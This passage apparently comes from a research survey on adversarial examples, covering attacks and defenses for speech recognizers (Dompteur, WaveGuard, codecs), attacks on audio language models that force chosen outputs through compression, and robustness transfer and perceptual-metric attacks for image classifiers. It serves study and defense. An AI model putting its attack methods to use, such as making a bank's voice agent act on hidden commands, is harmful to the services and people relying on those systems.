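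Eisenhofer and colleagues also retrained Kaldi on filtered speech, because the ordinary version relies on sounds that people can't hear. Its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when they removed those sounds from its input. The retrained version's error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness in ordinary recognizers. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) built an attack that only deletes the masked parts of a recording, much as Dompteur's filter does at Φ = 0. It caused transcription errors in three recognizers, including Google's speech service.

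The filter doesn't guarantee that a working attack will be audible, because it checks the level of the altered recording, not the level of the change. An attacker can make a loud component slightly louder, and the filter will let the change through even if nobody would notice it. Experiments are needed to determine whether such small changes are enough to fool the recognizer.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

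Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur with an adaptive white-box attack, which used gradients through both filters and ignored any part of the sound that the filters would delete. They aimed to make Dompteur transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They ran the attack with four step sizes, for up to 2,000 steps each, and kept the least noisy result that worked.

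The last column gives the energy of the speech relative to the added noise, averaged over short segments of the successful attacks. A negative number means the noise is stronger than the speech.

| System under attack | Attacks that worked | Speech relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, hidden attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
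| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

At Φ = 0, where the filter deletes only what people can't hear, every attack worked. The noise had about 3.4 times as much energy as in the hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi, which is a modest setback for the attacker. Most of the protection came from larger values of Φ, which also discard sounds that people can hear.

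The paper's main figure is an average increase in noise of 24.33 dB over the hidden attack, or roughly 270 times as much energy. It comes from Φ = 12, where only two attacks worked. At Φ = 9, where 27 attacks worked, the increase is about 16 dB, or nearly 40 times as much energy.

At the strongest setting, Φ = 14, no attack worked, but the word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%. That is about 40% higher than the 5.55% of the best model with only a band filter. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose recordings and a target phrase that made attacks easier, but they warn that other combinations might still succeed.

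The band filter contributed little to security. With the hearing filter off, the researchers tried six narrower bands on 20 recordings each. Between 11 and 20 of the attacks worked, depending on the band, and the noise level hardly changed because the attacker moved the noise into the band the filter kept. *AudioFool* (2023) makes the same point about an attacker who knows which frequencies a filter keeps. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests a low-pass filter as a defense for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, and these findings are a reason for caution about that defense.

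### What listeners heard

Noise energy is a poor guide to what people hear, so Eisenhofer and colleagues also recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of 36 clips from 0 to 100. The clips came in sets of six: the original, a hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi, three attacks on Dompteur (with the margin Φ at 0, 6 and 12 dB), and a deliberately noisier version. For each set, the researchers picked a recording whose attack at Φ = 12 was among the least noisy.

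The Dompteur paper concludes that people can easily tell attacks on the system from clean recordings and from hidden attacks on Kaldi. The type of clip explained about 77% of the variation in ratings. But that figure includes the clean original and the deliberately noisy clip, and the study excluded anyone who couldn't tell those two apart, so a large overall effect was almost certain. The conclusion is easy to believe at Φ = 12, where the noise in attacked speech is far stronger than the speech, but the overall figure is much weaker evidence for it at Φ = 0.

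### How a fixed limit misstates these defenses

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) is a defense that needs no retraining. It transcribes a recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation that should preserve the speech. If the two transcripts differ too much, it flags the recording as an attack.

Two of its five transformations rebuild the sound from a description based on human hearing or speech. The "Mel" transformation keeps a coarse spectrum whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as the ear separates them. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond slice by the shape of the vocal tract that could have produced it. The other three reduce the sampling rate, round the sample values, or weaken high and low frequencies.

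All five caught nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and of the hidden attacks by Qin and colleagues when the attackers were unaware of the defense. Hussain and colleagues then built an attack on DeepSpeech designed to make both transcripts match the attacker's phrase, and tested it on 100 recordings.

The table gives the L∞ limit at the start of the search, for sample values that run from −32,768 to 32,767. The search tightens the limit whenever it succeeds, so the final change can be smaller. The detection score is the chance that WaveGuard rates a random attacked clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

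| Transformation | Starting limit | Average peak of the change | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | – |
| Weaker high and low frequencies | 500 | 92 | 0.45 |
| Rounded values | 500 | 215 | 0.11 |
| Mel | 500 | 500 | 0.97 |
| Mel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| Mel | 4,000 | 2,461 | 0.48 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 0.21 |

The Mel defense would look nearly perfect if evaluated at a limit of 500 and worthless at a limit of 4,000. A single score at a fixed limit can't show the more useful result, which is that beating either of the two speech-based transformations took a change more than 25 times larger than fooling the undefended model did.

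Dompteur has the same problem. If the limit were loose enough to allow all the successful attacks, ordinary Kaldi and Dompteur at Φ = 3 would both score zero, because the attacks succeeded on all 50 recordings against both systems. Yet the attacks on Dompteur needed about three times as much noise energy as the unhidden attack on Kaldi.

The size of the change needed to beat a defense doesn't establish whether people would hear it. Hussain and colleagues measured peak loudness but ran no listening test. When the Mel and LPC defenses failed, the change peaked only 15 to 17 dB below the recording. Qin and colleagues' listeners often heard noise in ordinary norm-limited attacks, so a change this loud is almost certainly audible.

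The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC crudely, computing gradients as if the transformation did nothing. WaveGuard caught every attack, even at a limit of 16,000, where the change was louder than the recording. The researchers beat the same defense at about 2,170 by using a more accurate gradient.

### Compression as a ready-made defense

MP3 encoders rely on the same kind of hearing model as Dompteur, so compressing every recording before recognition could be a simpler defense. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) found only a small benefit. Against an attack that didn't take the defense into account, compression lowered the character error rate from 62.2% to 57.4%, compared with 17.8% on clean speech.

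But this was a poor test of whether MP3 removes hidden noise, because the researchers hadn't tried to hide the noise, which was usually stronger than the speech. Compression also made ordinary background noise more harmful. With moderate white noise, it raised the share of wrong characters from 32.7% to 51.2%.

An attacker who expects MP3 compression can design the attack to survive it, as Carlini and Wagner did. The gradient shortcut that failed against LPC worked against MP3.

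Newer codecs use neural networks to compress sound into a sequence of entries from learned codebooks. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three of them as defenses for Whisper. A weak attack that did not account for the codecs raised the word error rate to 38% without a defense, 19–20% with MP3 or Opus (a codec common in internet calls), and 9–11% with the neural codecs.

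They then gave an attacker knowledge of the codec and a limit five times larger, but the error rate with neural codecs was only about 7%. An attacker with more knowledge and freedom should do at least as well, so the attack was probably weak. It had used the same gradient shortcut. When Prescott and colleagues replaced the shortcut with a smooth approximation of how the codec chooses its entries, the attack did much more damage at the settings that had looked safest. They scored every attack at fixed L∞ limits, so their results don't show how loud an attack must be to get past a neural codec.

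### Attacks built to survive the filtering

No published attack seems to have targeted Dompteur since 2021, so the evidence for it still comes from its designers. Researchers have done more work on WaveGuard and compression, using newer speech models.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts speech into the internal features of a speech network, alters those features, and synthesizes new audio from them instead of adding noise to the recording. The attack aims only to garble the transcript, and its search does not account for any defense. When WaveGuard processed the audio before Whisper transcribed it, the word error rate from a standard gradient attack fell from 61% to 15%, but the rate for the resynthesized speech was still 57%. One attack that added noise to the waveform reached 55%, so resynthesis made little difference against WaveGuard. It made a much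 larger difference against a low-pass filter and adversarially trained models.

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models that accept sound produce a specific output. They searched for changes in the internal representation of a neural codec, and passed the audio through real Opus compression at varying quality during the search. These changes fall mostly below 4,000 Hz, where codecs preserve the most detail.

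In a test on 50 banking requests, a codec attack got Qwen2-Audio, an open model, to output the attacker's phrase 88% of the time after Opus compression at 128 kilobits per second. An attack on the waveform, with the same training and the same amount of noise, reached 26%. The codec attack also worked 88% of the time after MP3 compression at the same bitrate, although MP3 was never used in the search for the attack. AAC, another common format, cut the success rate to 2% on this model but only to 66% on a newer one, Qwen2.5-Omni.

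This is strong evidence against relying on compression to stop attacks, but compression may have partly succeeded by Dompteur's standard. Roh and colleagues say that an attack has to put energy where the codec preserves sound, and that this energy "is audible". In the banking clips, the added sound had about a quarter of the speech's energy. But the researchers also describe their altered music as "not obviously corrupted to a casual listener", and they report no listening test for either claim.

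### Audible but not suspicious

Dompteur's listeners rated sound quality with the clean original for comparison. A low rating shows that a clip sounds bad, but not that anyone would suspect an attack. People hear static from poor phone lines and cheap microphones every day, and hardly anyone treats it as a sign of tampering.

An attacker can also choose a recording in which extra noise is less noticeable. At Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks hidden in music worked against Dompteur, and the music had about 40 times as much energy as the noise. At Φ = 0, all 50 worked, and the noise was weaker relative to the music than in unhidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that music's large swings in volume inflate this ratio, and they say the music clips sound about as distorted as the speech. With birdsong, only 31 of 50 attacks worked at Φ = 6, and the noise was stronger than the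 birdsong.

Discarding inaudible sound may add less protection against attacks played through a loudspeaker. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* reports that listeners still perceived its attacks as noise, despite a penalty meant to hide them, even though the target had no filter to remove inaudible sound.

Eisenhofer and colleagues set a stricter goal for future work, that of forcing attackers to change a recording so much that a listener hears the attacker's command. That would help a person who might otherwise dismiss the sound as static, but not when software acts on the audio before anyone hears it. This could happen in the settings Roh and colleagues chose: a bank's voice agent, an automated job interview and a copyright check on uploaded music.

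## Whether defenses trained under one limit hold against other changes

Researchers usually score an image defense under the same norm they used to train it. An attacker can pick a different kind of change, so the score is only useful if robustness to one kind carries over to others.

### How a transfer test works

In a transfer test, researchers train a model against one kind of change and attack it with another. Matching the strengths of the two changes is difficult because they may have no common unit, as with an L∞ change of 8/255 and a rotation of 8 degrees. A model may therefore seem to resist a new kind of change only because the researchers applied it weakly.

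Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, dealt with this by varying the strength of the changes in both training and attack. They trained copies of the ResNet-50 network on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one kind of change (L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping or a change to the image's JPEG encoding) up to one maximum strength. They then attacked every copy with 32 combinations of kind and strength.

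Kang and colleagues also set rules for the range of attack strengths. At the weakest, a model trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary model does on unaltered images. At the strongest, the attack should either confuse people or greatly reduce the accuracy of even a model trained against it. When the researchers deliberately broke these rules, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

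Training against strong elastic warping generally raised accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against every other kind of change. L2 training did better, giving slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

### Changes that pixel norms describe badly

Many of these attacks still use an Lp limit, but they apply it to the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixel values. If A is the effect and δ its settings, the attacker solves

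$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

A small change in the settings can alter a great many pixels.

| Change | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One angle and two offsets for the whole picture |
| Elastic warping | How far each pixel moves, smoothed so that neighbors move together |
| Recoloring | A rule that replaces each color with a similar one |
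| JPEG-domain change | The strength of the wave patterns that JPEG stores for each small block |
| Fog | The parameters of a program that draws fog |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of flakes at random places |
| Visible patch | Every pixel inside a small region, with no limit on the values |

Attackers can also make visible changes where people are less likely to look. In one example, *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) allowed changes of up to 4/255 on the main object and 20/255 in the background. The attack could also penalize backgrounds that a model of human gaze predicted would draw attention. These attacks defeated classifiers with standard norm-based defenses. It is less certain that the altered images look unsuspicious, because the evidence for that comes from the gaze model.

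### Rotations and shifts

An attacker can rotate a picture without knowing anything about the model. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width and height. For each image, they tried 775 combinations and counted the model as correct only if it was right on all of them.

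| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 31.4% |

L∞ training hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and did a lot of harm on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%, so lost content at the edges doesn't explain the failures.

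The usual gradient-based search would have missed most of this vulnerability. It left the ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random rotations and shifts reduced accuracy to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a search that follows the gradient gets stuck. An evaluator who relied on this search, the standard tool for norm-bounded attacks, would have thought the model fairly robust.

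Engstrom and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts improved robustness, as did taking a majority vote over several transformed copies of each input. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But when the researchers combined rotations and shifts with L∞ noise, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone.

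People would certainly notice a 30-degree tilt. These results are therefore about changes that preserve the label, and say little about imperceptible ones.

### ImageNet-UA and its calibration

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned the transfer test into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It scores a model against attacks that its designers should not have used in training. For each attack A, the score is

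$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy at strength ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy that a model trained against A achieves at that strength. A score of 100 means that the model does as well overall as models trained against that attack. For each attack, Kang and colleagues chose the six strengths whose ATA values came closest to those of the L∞ attack, so that snow and L∞ noise would be about equally hard to defend against.

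The overall score is the average over six attacks: L1, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (an overlay of striped patterns). The table shows some of the 100-class results. Only the second column gives ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ score | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
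| L∞ of 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2 of 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ of 16/255 and L2 of 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

A good deal of robustness carried over, since even L∞ training tripled the average score. But raising the L∞ training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score while making the model worse against everything else, a decline that a developer who looked only at the L∞ score would have mistaken for progress.

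Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power of training on L2 alone and raised the score by 0.2 points. There was plenty of room for improvement, because a model trained against any one of these attacks could score above 80 on that attack.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) tried to make training less specific to one limit. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, they replaced the fixed limit with a penalty on the change's L2 size, which lets the training attack make larger changes to pictures that the model classifies confidently. Their method's average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on 100 ImageNet classes than that of the best earlier methods, which included training with a learned perceptual metric.

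### The 2023 revision

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. They built 19 attacks and used eight in the main score, including wood-grain rings, shifted color bands, colored polygons and pixelation. The new score, UA2, averages accuracy over the eight attacks, each at one medium strength. It is easier to interpret than the old ratio, but it depends more on how well the researchers matched the attacks' strengths.

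People could still label most of the attacked pictures correctly. Four raters labeled each image, and their majority vote was correct for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of clean ones. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for pictures with shifted color bands.

The models below classify images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ViT, ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are newer and stronger networks than ResNet-50. The figures are percentages.

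| Model | Unaltered | L∞ of 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ of 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 of 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞ of 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
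| DINOv2-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 |

The best model scored 27.7%, far below the raters. The comparison is rough, because the raters chose from a short list of labels and the attacks were aimed at models. But the pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

DINOv2's first place is doubtful. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger L∞ attack, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points. The eight UA2 attacks use the same basic search as the weaker L∞ attack, so DINOv2's accuracy against them may be overstated too.

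Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the search for the worst settings. With random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 55.2% of the pictures correctly. The L∞-trained version classified only 40.6% correctly, partly because it was already 22 points worse on unaltered pictures. So this defense helped against an attacker who searches for the worst settings, but it lowered accuracy under accidental distortions.

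### Training against several kinds at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) show in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training a model against every kind of change its designers can think of cannot always make it robust to all of them, even in principle.

Suppose the true label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature is 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 97.7% of the time, so a model could rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones.

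An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move every weak feature from an average of 0.02 to −0.02, making them indistinguishable from those of the opposite class. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can instead flip the strong feature. After the L∞ attack, a positive input usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that lean toward −1. A negative input after the L1 attack has exactly the same distribution, so no model can tell the two apart, and any model's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

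Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. Real photographs are much more complicated than this example, so the proofs don't show how large the conflict is in practice.

The "max" training strategy uses only the most damaging attack on each training image, while the "avg" strategy uses all of them. Models trained each way were then scored on union accuracy, the share of images on which a model resists every kind of attack.

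On CIFAR-10, a model trained only against L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against those changes, but 16.4% when the attacker could also use L1 changes. Training on both with the "max" strategy raised this to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible if the two defenses didn't interfere. For L∞ noise together with rotations and shifts, the same strategy reached 65.7%, also about five points below what would be possible without interference. Across the experiments, training one model against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate model for each.

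An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change. Giving each picture a smaller rotation and weaker noise reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%, although the model had trained on rotation and noise separately.

The worst result came from MNIST. Separate models could resist L∞, L1 and L2 changes, but one model trained on all three had a union accuracy of only about 50%. This was partly due to a flaw in the training. The model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which protects against small L∞ changes. An L1 or L2 attacker can still push a few pixels past the threshold, but a gradient-based attack can't find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero. The attacks used in training therefore failed, and the model looked safe until the researchers tried attacks that don't need gradients.

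Training on several norms can still help with changes outside all of them. In Kaufmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a model trained this way scored 51.1% on the unseen attacks, about 11 points above an L∞-trained model at 39.8%. They report a larger gain because they give 21.4% as the score of the best single-norm model, even though their own results include the L∞-trained one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

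Much of the newer work tests combinations of norms, which is an easier form of transfer than from a norm to snow or warping. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case for each model. L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh had found seven years earlier.

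Progress in training against L1, L2 and L∞ together has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized networks and reports a union accuracy of 39.65% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 37.52% for the best earlier method it tested. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), it reports 18.23%, compared with 15.86%. *S2O* (2026) reports a record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of limits, one of which is L∞ of 8/255, L2 of 1.5 and L1 of 12.

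*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) makes the more realistic assumption that designers will learn of new attacks after release and have to update the model. Updating could shorten the time a model stays exposed, though somebody still has to discover each attack first.

A test on "unseen attacks" can also be easier than it sounds. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one attack and tested it on seven others. After training on the fast gradient sign method, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of which are closely related to that method. On the least similar attack, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 84.4%. The F1 score is better evidence of how the detector would handle something new,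 because the accuracy figure mostly measures how well it recognizes different versions of one technique.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented. It also gives some protection under other norms, but often very little. For example, a certificate for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture also covers L2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because a change's L∞ size is never larger than its L2 size. But a slightly larger L2 change could fall outside the certificate if it were all in one color value of one pixel. RobustBench's L2 limit is 0.5, about 16 times the L2 size that the certificate is guaranteed to cover.

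In the other direction, a certificate for an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255, because a change of that size to all 3,072 values has an L2 size of 0.5.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* cites a proof that certificates for L1 and L∞ together give one for every Lp norm. Even these certificates cover hardly any rotations, because shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can change nearby values by almost the full scale. The model may still classify the shifted picture correctly, but showing that requires a separate test or proof. Tramèr and Boneh noted that certified accuracy was already much lower than adversarial training seemed to achieve, and they expected the gap to grow if certificates had to cover several kinds of change.

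### Norm-based scores as a minimum test

There is still a good case for keeping norm-based tests, because they are easy to reproduce. The allowed changes are defined exactly, and AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs, needs no tuning. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, uses AutoAttack as its only standard measure of adversarial robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes AutoAttack for comparison but notes criticism that its changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

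Norm-based tests have also exposed defenses that barely worked. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, supposedly cut attackers' success rate to 0.5%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* recounts that a better norm-bounded attack then succeeded every time. The collapse of DINOv2's L∞ score is a more recent example.

Robustness under a norm also helps against attackers who can't see inside the model. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models. One of the strongest, which builds its changes on a substitute model, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended network and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained network from 2020. But these attacks stayed within an L∞ limit of 4/255, so the result doesn't show whether the defense holds against other kinds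 of change. Using a robust model as the substitute also raised one attack's success rate against the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55%.

ImageNet-UA gives mixed support to the argument that norm robustness is necessary but not sufficient. Among adversarially trained models, higher Lp robustness tended to accompany higher UA2 scores. But the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2, which had no L∞ robustness, had a UA2 score of 19.2%, well above that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. On elastic warping, it scored 39.1%, compared with 26.3% for the L∞-trained ViT.

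That result makes norm robustness look unnecessary only because UA2 averages over attacks. An attacker who could choose would use the JPEG attack, under which ConvNeXt-V2 classified none of the pictures correctly. The L∞-trained ViT does only slightly better against such an attacker, since colored polygons alone cut its accuracy to 8.1%.

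## Attacks and defenses built on a learned perceptual metric

A model trained under one norm remains vulnerable to changes that the norm measures badly. Training on several kinds of change still covers only the kinds its designers thought of. Some researchers therefore keep adversarial training but replace the norm with a perceptual metric. If that metric gave equally visible changes the same distance from the original, a single limit could cover noise, warping and recoloring.

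### How LPIPS measures a difference

Most of this work uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs two pictures through an image network and compares the network's internal activations. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version:

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \sqrt{\sum_{l} \frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{i}\big\|\hat g_{l,i}(x_1)-\hat g_{l,i}(x_2)\big\|_2^2}$$

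Here ĝ_{l,i}(x) is the list of activations at position i in layer l, scaled to length 1, and w_l and h_l are the layer's width and height.

Suppose a layer has two activations at some position, 3 and 4. Scaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. A change to the picture that doubles both activations adds nothing to the distance, because the scaled values stay the same. A change that swaps them gives 0.8 and 0.6, which adds 0.08 to the sum for that position.

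Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use five layers of AlexNet, for which the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2. Their usual limit is 0.5, which would allow each list of activations to turn by about 13 degrees if they all turned by the same angle.

The original LPIPS also weights the activations and leaves out the square root. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to a large set of human choices, in which people saw a reference patch and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the reference. Because the versions differ, an LPIPS score of 0.5 in one paper may not be on the same scale as 0.5 in another.

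### Using LPIPS as the distance limit

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal. If d* were the true perceptual distance between two pictures, an attacker who must go unnoticed could use any picture with d*(x, x̃) at or below some threshold, which may differ from image to image. Nobody can compute d*, so they substitute LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. The attacker may submit any x̃ that satisfies

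$$d(x,\tilde x) \le \varepsilon$$

This limit is harder to work with than a norm. Under L2, the best small step for an attacker follows the gradient of the loss, and it's easy to move a picture back inside the limit. Under LPIPS, both operations depend on a network. If J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the features respond to each pixel, the most damaging small step of a given LPIPS length is proportional to

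$$(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

The factor in front of the gradient enlarges the step in directions that hardly affect the features. An attacker who follows this rule looks for the changes that LPIPS weights least. Whether people notice those changes depends on how well LPIPS matches human vision.

Laidlaw and colleagues built one attack on this step, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD). Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

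$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The loss L is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it, much like the penalty that Qin and colleagues put on sound above the masking threshold.

The search starts from the original picture plus a little random noise. Each step follows the gradient of the whole expression, and its size, measured in LPIPS units, shrinks from ε to a tenth of ε. The first run uses λ = 0.01. If the picture ends up outside the limit, the attack raises λ tenfold and continues, for up to five rounds. If the last result is still outside, the attack moves it back inside the limit.

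The attacker also has to choose which network measures the distance. A self-bounded attack uses the classifier under attack, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate network, usually AlexNet.

### What the viewing study measured

To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs of pictures, each pair made up of an ImageNet photograph and an altered version. Online participants saw the two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether they were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each, with each attack aimed at classifiers adversarially trained against that attack.

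The table gives the share of pairs that people called different. For comparison, they called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

| Attack | Limits | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2, 4 and 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG-domain | – | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial warping | – | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recoloring | – | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
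| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack and compared it with these rates. With AlexNet's features, the correlation was 0.94. Even with an untrained network's features, LPIPS matched the rates better than L2 did.

That correlation uses at most 21 data points, each an average, and averaging hides how much individual images differ. LPIPS could predict that recoloring is generally more visible than warping and still be poor at predicting which recolored images people will notice, but a distance limit has to work on individual images. Fazlija and colleagues found that automated metrics were poor predictors of people's ratings of individual images, although those viewers had no original to compare them with.

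The result is compatible with Sen and colleagues' finding that network features did worst at matching what viewers notice. Sen and colleagues used only the last layer of a network, while LPIPS also includes early layers that respond to edges and texture. Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance with AlexNet but aimed their attacks at other networks, so the attack patterns were less likely to inflate the distance. Their test was also much easier, because it compared averages for attacks that people noticed between 6% and 75% of the time, while Sen and colleagues compared changes that were all just noticeable.

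Laidlaw and colleagues' own table shows a weakness in the LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the PPGD changes and 27% of the LPA changes. Some PPGD pictures may have stopped short of the limit, which would explain part of the gap. But we would also expect a gap if LPA, the stronger search, had found changes that people see and LPIPS underrates. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA at this limit as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% figure.

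### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training keeps Mądry and colleagues' formula but replaces the norm ball with the set of pictures within an LPIPS limit.

LPA is too slow to run on every training image, so training uses a faster version. It runs once, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final move back inside the limit. It also attacks only images the model already classifies correctly, which helps accuracy on unaltered images.

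Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against attacks at the medium strengths from the viewing study. The "All five" column gives the share of pictures on which a model resisted the attacks in all five preceding columns. A network with ordinary training resisted recoloring on 2.4% of pictures and the other attacks on none.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recoloring | All five | LPA |
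|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
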